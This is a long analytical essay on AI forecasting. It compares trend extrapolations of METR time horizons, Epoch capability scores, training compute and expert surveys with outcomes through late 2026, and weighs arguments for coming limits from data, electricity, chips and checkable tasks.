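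If a fifth technology of the same kind were due in year 9, the figure for year 7 would be only 5% higher, but the doubling would continue for two more years. The forecaster would need evidence beyond the first seven years of data to know whether that technology exists. Record life expectancy depended on a similar succession, when gains from fewer heart disease deaths followed gains from controlling infections.

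### What a good fit leaves open

METR's exponential has an r² of 0.98, and an exponential fitted to the example with four technologies would have an r² at least that high in year 7, just before growth collapsed. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling, even one less than a doubling away. Fitting a logistic curve well doesn't show where the ceiling is, either, since Ge and colleagues' curve was off by about 5 minutes on the models it was fitted to but by more than seven hours on Opus 4.6.

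The same data can fit several growth curves. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four on METR's results, including steady exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and growth that levels off. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts diverged. The 95% interval for when AI models reach a time horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth and July 2028 to March 2032 with one of the faster curves.

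Information from outside the curve can narrow the range of possible ceilings. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a phone maker can't sell a first smartphone to more adults than live in the country. When no such bound is known, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one. They warn that the estimate may instead be too high if damping is strong at the start and then grows slowly. Under their rule, Ge and colleagues' estimated ceiling of about four and a half hours for time horizons would have been a minimum.

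## How have trend lines and predicted slowdowns fared in AI forecasting?

Most AI forecasts made in 2025 for dates that have now passed were too low. Many of them extended a trend, but they were still too low because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters doubted that the new pace would last. Extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were too high, most clearly for the growth of training compute after 2018.

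### The time-horizon trend

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but that figure was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The best model in their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

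Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026. By then the best public models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, as Faisal reported, and task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length of one hour in February 2025 and extends it to the date of the update.

| Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
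|---|---|
| 207 days, the average since 2019 | 8 hours |
| 5 months | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 37 hours |
| 3 months | 125 hours |
| Outcome | about 40 hours |

The outcome was almost five times what the long-run trend line predicted, a gap of more than two doublings. The faster range included the outcome, but its upper end was seven times its lower end because it relied on just six models.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more tasks, including twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but those for recent periods became shorter. The last column shows projections using each new doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks.

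| Base period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 36 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 89 hours |

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the last two rows. Even when the forecast started only a year before the outcome, the choice of base period changed it by a factor of more than four.

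The models were the same in both sets of estimates. On the new tasks, the time horizon of the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The implied doubling time between those two models therefore fell from 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

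A later correction instead lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, after METR fixed a modelling mistake in March 2026 (METR, 2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. Spread over the period since 2023, it would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to only about 137 days.

The apparent speed-up could also come from an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so once a model starts to master them, a small gain in ability adds a lot to its measured horizon. GPT-4 entered that range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by February 2025. But the horizon then rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 113 days, on tasks where the scale is close to even. The uneven scale may therefore explain some of the speed-up in 2023 and 2024, but not the pace since.

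ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias that nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, because less skilled people would have taken longer. True growth would then be faster than METR's figure.

### The faster slope on the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar break. Epoch AI found that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

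To check whether the break was real, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested each curve on held-out data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, and a pair of separate straight lines predicted those three best. Vallin and Meslé had found the same kind of pattern in record life expectancy, where each new segment began with a new driver.

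Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of June 2024, scores 130. Extending the old slope from there gives 149 for November 2026, and extending the new slope gives 166. The best score that month was 174, which is 25 points above the old slope's projection and 8 points above the new one's.

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities were rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and they forecast the next three years by extending that line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so the slope is equivalent to about 13 index points a year. The line gives about 167 for November 2026, which is 7 points too low, or roughly half a year behind. They had cautioned that the line ignores the drivers of the trend, but the risk they mentioned was a slowdown.

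The slope may have steepened again. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so the record rose by 20 points in the following year. However, one year is a short period for estimating a slope, and Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval is 7 points wide. Epoch AI also switched the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

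### Cotra's forecast and the pull of the older trend

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. At the time, the leading model's time horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Because recent growth might have been faster than that trend, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

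Going from 5 hours to 24 in that time requires a doubling about every 178 days, which is much closer to the long-run pace than to the recent one. Reaching 40 hours requires a doubling every 134 days. Two weeks later, METR published a central estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023. Cotra had therefore given only about a one-in-five chance that growth would match or exceed the pace of the previous three years.

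Five weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which meant that half of the predicted growth from 5 hours to 24, measured in doublings, had already happened. The estimate's interval was so wide that it included both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a horizon well above Cotra's 80th percentile. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and was persuaded more by the model's success on most of the tasks longer than eight hours and by the work of AI agents on a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

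In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. At METR's pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in November to about 50 by 31 December. The January median would then be one doubling too low and the March guess one doubling too high.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would still be meaningful for tasks of that length. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into shorter tasks, just as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred short tasks. If AI models can do 80-hour tasks and divide the work themselves, they might handle much longer projects without becoming more capable. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project.

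Other forecasters leaned towards the older trend for similar reasons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, described an earlier hope that horizons might reach eight hours by that month, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025. The post suggested that this pace might reflect a one-off jump from a single model, o3, and forecast doublings about every 170 days for the next two years. That rate gives a horizon of 15 hours on 20 November 2026 if we start from GPT-5's original figure, or 24 hours if we start from METR's revised one. Correcting a forecast that was too high led to one that was too low, the reverse of what happened to the Social Security Trustees between 1974 and 1980.

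*METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific reason for a slowdown. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total spending only while it is a small share of the total, so the post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The pace at the time of writing was tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR found the same pace that November. The forecast has been wrong for most of 2026, but it also covers 2027.

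### The compute trend that slowed

In May 2018, OpenAI published a chart showing that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a factor of 11.5 per year. OpenAI didn't claim to know how long this would last, but the chart made it tempting to extend the trend.

Growth since then has been much slower. According to a wiki page titled *Epoch AI*, training compute in Epoch AI's data grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, which is a doubling every 5.6 months. Over six years, the OpenAI pace would multiply compute about 2.4 million times and the Epoch AI pace about 7,000 times, so a forecast that extended the 2018 line to 2024 would have been more than 300 times too high. The true factor could be larger or smaller, because the two series cover different sets of models and the Epoch AI average includes the fast years before 2018.

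The early growth couldn't last. In 2012, researchers could train a record-breaking model on two graphics cards, and a few years later companies were using hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The computing power a dollar could buy took far longer than 3.4 months to double, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. A budget that starts at a few thousand dollars can grow tenfold a year, but it can't keep that pace for long once it reaches hundreds of millions.

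The forecasters who discounted the fast time-horizon trend in 2025 were applying this lesson, since people had already been wrong once when they extrapolated a short, steep series from a low base. Training compute still grew more than fourfold a year, however. That was slower than the 2018 trend line, yet progress on the Epoch capabilities index sped up. A forecast that extrapolates an input such as compute can therefore be badly wrong even when progress in capabilities does not slow at all.

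### AI 2027 and assumed acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI models take over more and more of AI research, which speeds up the development of better models and leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Its time-horizon curve is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

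The first results were below that curve. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5 with the scenario. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario required 85% by the end of August 2025 and the best score was about 75%.

The scenario looked better a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. After 16 months, events were therefore two to five months behind the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario showed the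 course of events the project thought most likely, which was faster than its median forecast.

By November, the same group thought the scenario had been too slow in predicting when AI would speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

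One grade compares the general pace of events with the scenario, and the other compares how much AI speeds up AI research. The second rests on much weaker evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the lower end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, and much of that evidence allowed several interpretations.

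Progress was already fast during the comparison period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period falls after the break in the Epoch index. If METR is right, Anthropic doubled a pace that most forecasters in 2025 had expected to slow.

Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecasts earlier. They now think it likely that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Several of their new estimates extend a recent trend and range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

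The scenario is least accurate on tasks from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google found in their internal use of AI.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with the outcomes in October 2026.

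| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Todd 32% at the end of 2026, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, best score | Todd 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most said 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most said 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
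| OpenAI and Anthropic, annual revenue | Superforecasters said $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts came closer but their forecasts were still too low. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

The forecasts missed by different amounts because they assumed different rates of progress. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. The typical panel member expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, which requires a doubling every 179 days, roughly the long-run trend. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 had already scored 27% on the first three tiers in August 2025, so Todd's forecast of 32% implied a gain of only five points over the next 16 months. Most of the panel predicted even less progress.

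A percentage score hides its own trend. Todd had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. This follows from the curve behind the Epoch index. If a score is σ(α(C − D)), then

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D).

The left side is called the log odds. If capability C rises steadily, the log odds rise in a straight line, even though the score follows an S-curve. With natural logarithms, a rise in score from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log odds and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20.

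Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 1% on FrontierMath (log odds of −4.6), and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27% (−1.0). Extending a straight line through these log odds by release date gives 57% for the end of 2025, which is 17 points too high, and 93% for mid-September 2026, which is 1 point too low. This backtest uses only two models and benefits from hindsight, so it should not be expected to be this accurate again. But it used only data that the panel also had, and its errors are small compared with the error in the panel's forecast of 32%.

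Todd gives another reason for underestimating progress. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or return to the average, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. If the two paths were equally likely, this was reasonable, and one bad outcome doesn't prove otherwise. The errors also aren't independent, because every question in the table except perhaps the one on work tasks depended on whether the same speed-up would last. Five misses in the same direction are therefore little more evidence than one or two would be. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might all have guessed too high.

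### The survey on unsolved mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median was about 28 years too late.

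Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He was wrong partly because he expected slower progress on FrontierMath, and partly because he assumed a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea. That assumption put a ceiling on his forecast, because it allowed scores to keep rising without any original mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

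Forecasters had no chart they could have extended to this result. The researchers had to judge how far the measured skills were from the unmeasured one, and such judgements have changed a lot in a short time. Sarma and colleagues describe two large surveys, a year apart, on when machines will outperform people at every task. The median moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. None of these dates has arrived, so the earlier forecasts haven't been proved wrong, but forecasts that move 13 or 48 years in a single year can't have been very firmly based. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust.

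### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that larger neural networks would remain unreliable, that they predicted words without understanding them, and that the returns from scaling might already be diminishing. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

The claim about diminishing returns did badly. GPT-4 came out a year later with an index score of 126, and the record has risen by almost 50 points since. The claim about reliability did better, since 80% horizons are still several times shorter than 50% horizons. But 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, so unreliability has delayed each capability without preventing it.

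Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a narrower claim in November 2024, when he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. At a conference the next month, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. He expected researchers to find something else to scale, and was not predicting an end to progress.

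Ho and colleagues' scores support him on the relative returns. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, relied on more pretraining and had no reasoning training. It scored 2.09, up from 1.77 for GPT-4o, but the reasoning model o1 had already reached 2.28 two months earlier. Pretraining was still producing gains, so "plateaued" was too strong, but reasoning was producing larger ones. The August 2025 LessWrong post on GPT-5 likewise described that model as a sign that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

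Many people nevertheless took the news as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Epoch AI dates the start of faster growth in time horizons to October 2024, a month before the interview. Observers of life expectancy made a similar mistake in the 1960s, just before deaths from heart disease began to fall.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

The best-known failed AI forecasts overestimated progress. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within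 five years, or perhaps ten. Elon Musk predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

None of these predictions extended a series of measurements. Simon and Newell had no record of chess programs' strength because such programs barely existed. By around 1990 there was a record, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the programs' rising ratings to predict that one would beat the world champion by 1998. For self-driving cars, a chart of the distance driven between human interventions could have shown how far the technology was from working unsupervised, but the yearly promises included no such chart.

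People remember confident failures, so a list of them can't show how often optimists are wrong. More recent optimists have done better. Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress in the past 18 months, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

One of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish forecasters, gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at almost every task before 2028. That is a higher bar than Anthropic's, but their estimate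 suggests that Anthropic's date was somewhat too early.

| Approach | Typical error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the long-run trend in capabilities | Too low, by a factor of almost five for time horizons after 21 months | The base period included slower years before 2024 |
| Extending the recent trend in capabilities | Errors in both directions, up to a few-fold | Few models, and a slope that changed with METR's tasks |
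| Extending the 2018 trend in training compute | Too high, by a factor in the hundreds after six years | Budgets could not keep growing from a small base at the same rate |
| Averaging the recent and older trends | Too low, by about one doubling for Cotra | Forecasters treated the speed-up as possibly temporary |
| Assuming acceleration, as in *AI 2027* | Two to five months too early overall, but too low on revenue | The speed-up came later than the scenario's curve |
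| Expert and public judgement | Too low on capabilities, about right on the wider economy | Capped scores hid the trend, and forecasters assumed a gap before original work |
| Claims of a wall | Too low when people applied them to AI as a whole | One driver weakened while another took over |
| Predictions without a measured series | Too high, often by decades | Nothing showed how far away the goal was |

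## Which arguments for a coming limit on AI progress carry weight?

Some drivers of AI progress are growing much faster than the economy that supplies them, so they will have to slow down. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year, while the world economy grows by a few per cent. A forecaster who knows how much of a resource is left and how fast companies are using it up can estimate roughly when it will run short. Other proposed limits rest on the forecaster's inability to name the next method, as Dublin's did when he based it on the lowest death rates he could imagine. Several arguments about AI correctly calculate when the present method will run short of resources, but then assume that nobody will find another method.

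### Human-written text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that AI developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The estimate of high-quality text covered a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Two later findings showed that it was too low. Carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated works do, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Models can also keep learning from the same text when they read it several times, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

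In its 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply of training text from the size of the web. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but training on the text repeatedly makes each remaining token worth three to five. The result is the equivalent of about 150 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's central estimate is 300 trillion.

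The date also depends on how developers use the text. They often overtrain smaller models, using more text than would be ideal, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

| Published | Text counted | Stock in tokens | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | About 10 trillion | Before 2026 |
| 2022 | Low-quality text | – | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2024 | All usable public text, with repeats | 300 trillion | 2026 to 2032, median 2028 |
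| 2024 | Same, with fivefold overtraining | 300 trillion | 2027 |
| 2024 | Same, with hundredfold overtraining | 300 trillion | 2025 |

The 2022 forecast was badly wrong about the amount of text, but fast growth in demand kept the error in the date small. The estimated stock grew thirtyfold between the two versions, while the date moved by only four years if the first forecast's date was 2024, as Epoch AI later said. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, or 33-fold over four years. At that rate, discovering ten times more text would delay the shortage by just 2.6 years.

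Good text appears to be getting scarce. Epoch AI had expected developers to spend far more on data if it became a bottleneck. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article published by 钛媒体 in July 2026, describes AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time, which raised booksellers' sales fivefold within months. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells expert-assisted training data, grew about 18-fold in a year. But investors value Snorkel at $3.5 billion, so data still costs far less than computing power.

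Developers have several ways to stretch a fixed supply of text. *q0* (2026), a paper on repeated training, cites a 2023 experiment which found that models learn nearly as much from the first four passes over a text as from new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines older techniques such as ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that with ensembling, extra compute kept improving results on a fixed dataset of 100 million tokens. That is one three-millionth of the estimated stock, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

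Developers can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Epoch AI calculates that this would let them increase compute up to a hundredfold before the gains level off. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, that takes about three years, so the limited supply of text would become a constraint in 2031 rather than 2028.

The largest substitute for new text is reinforcement learning, which needs much less of it but requires tasks and a way to grade the answers. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that AI-generated training data had reliably improved models only in narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. AI has since advanced very fast in those domains. The forecast of a text shortage may still be right, but anyone who used it in 2022 to predict that AI progress would stall by 2026 was wrong.

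### One training run, continued to 2033

A bigger training run needs more money, electricity and chips, so a single calculation can estimate all three. AI companies seldom publish the cost of a run, so this calculation starts by assuming that the largest run at the end of 2026 takes 10²⁷ calculations, about what the long-run trend implies. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, working at 40% of that speed, would need 700 million hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $1.4 billion. Finishing it in 100 days takes 290,000 chips, which draw 0.4 gigawatts if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

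If compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year while chips do 47% more work per dollar and per watt each year, cost and power use will triple every year. World output is about $120 trillion, and in the table it grows by 5% a year in dollars.

| End of | Calculations | Cost | Share of world output | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 0.001% | 0.4 GW |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | $13 billion | 0.01% | 4 GW |
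| 2030 | 4 × 10²⁹ | $113 billion | 0.08% | 33 GW |
| 2032 | 7 × 10³⁰ | $1.0 trillion | 0.6% | 295 GW |
| 2033 | 3 × 10³¹ | $3.1 trillion | 1.8% | 886 GW |

If the cost of the largest training run triples each year, it would reach 1% of world output in mid-2033. If it only doubles each year, that would happen in 2037. The estimate of the starting cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but with yearly tripling that would shift the date by only about eight months.

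Companies also need compute for experiments. One version of the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training uses a tenth of a company's research compute. On that assumption, one company's research compute would cost 1% of world output by early 2031. US private investment in AI companies was $285.88 billion in 2025, or about a quarter of 1% of world output, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That figure excludes large technology companies' spending on their own data centres.

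Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending forecasts from September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown may come later than that, because revenue has grown faster than expected. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Such growth could fund spending that triples every year, but it can't last long either, because revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, growing eightfold a year, would exceed world output before the end of 2029.

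Electricity becomes hard to obtain sooner than money. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so the run at the end of 2030 would take more than 6% of that, and the run two years later would take more than half. On these assumptions, electricity forces a slowdown around 2030. Companies can delay the slowdown by spreading a run over several sites, or by running it for twice as long on half the power. Local opposition could make the slowdown come earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

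Chips were the only major limit developers had already hit by 2024, when Epoch AI described them as scarce but rapidly growing in supply. The training run at the end of 2030 would need more than 100 million chips of 2026 quality, each with fast memory that only a few companies make. Better chips would reduce that number, and memory makers can convert production lines that now serve phones and computers. New factories take years to build, however, so the supply of chips and memory limits how fast compute can grow but doesn't set a maximum.

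### Time to build and to run experiments

Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. In a hypothetical case, compute starts out growing 4.4-fold a year, or tenfold every 19 months. If each tenfold larger project takes a year longer to build than the last, and companies still start one every 19 months, the projects are finished 31 months apart. Compute then grows only 2.5-fold a year, even with no shortage of resources. Companies can avoid some of this delay by starting projects earlier, but then they must commit the money before they know whether the previous project paid off.

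Experiments take time too. A researcher with a new training method has to train a model with it and wait for the result, and hiring more researchers doesn't make the chips run faster. Laboratories get around this by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. Nobody has given a convincing date for this limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

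### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof in moments, but it's harder to check whether a business plan is wise, and the answer may take years to emerge. If developers run out of tasks with checkable answers, or if skill at those tasks doesn't transfer to others, progress could slow on much of the work that people do.

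METR's November finding that models did much worse on tasks needing judgement fits this argument. But there is no estimate of how many checkable tasks exist or when they will run out, and developers keep making more tasks checkable. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR counts a task as well specified if a language model can grade it. Experts can also write down how they judge a case. 姚 describes a project at a New York cancer centre in which specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and refined them against 3,200 records hand-labelled by experts. The resulting model classified a type of cancer with 93% accuracy.

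*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 from another limit on reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 4.4-fold. Its share rises to 11%, 26% and 59% over three years, and in the fourth year it would have to exceed 100%. The arithmetic is sound, but it limits only how long one driver of progress can grow faster than total training compute. The date depends on the starting share, which outsiders don't know.

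### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

A forecast of less compute is useful only with some way to convert it into a forecast of capability. Whitfill and colleagues built a model for this purpose. They write the time horizon as

Y = F(A × C),

where C is the compute used in training and A measures how much better algorithms multiply its effect. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

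E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. When training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from an earlier study of OpenAI. With these values, the formula gives 0.89, so a given slowdown in compute growth produces a proportional slowdown in time horizons.

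| Compute growth per year | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|
| 4.4-fold | 193 days |
| 3-fold | 260 days |
| 2-fold | 412 days |
| 1.5-fold | 705 days |

The first row is close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured, although it uses the growth of training compute as a stand-in for all research compute. None of the rows contains a ceiling, and in each, time horizons keep growing exponentially as long as compute does.

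To test the model, the team compared large and small language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in compute but use the same algorithms. If the model being tested is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope everywhere. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently each language model had used its compute. The points levelled off slightly at the top. The team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and calls the evidence limited.

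With OpenAI's spending forecasts as input, AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. For an 80% horizon of one month, the delay is seven years. A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings after the change comes 14 months late, and one six doublings after it comes 42 months late.

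The results are sensitive to the levelling-off in the test data. When the team let γ decline as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

The trend the model starts from has already proved too slow. If it predicted a one-month horizon in 2029, it predicted a one-week horizon, two doublings shorter, about 14 months earlier, in 2027 or 2028. METR found AI systems completing week-long tasks in November 2026. The model also assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by experiments and never by the supply of researchers. This rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research, which is the main argument against a coming limit.

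### AI that speeds up AI research

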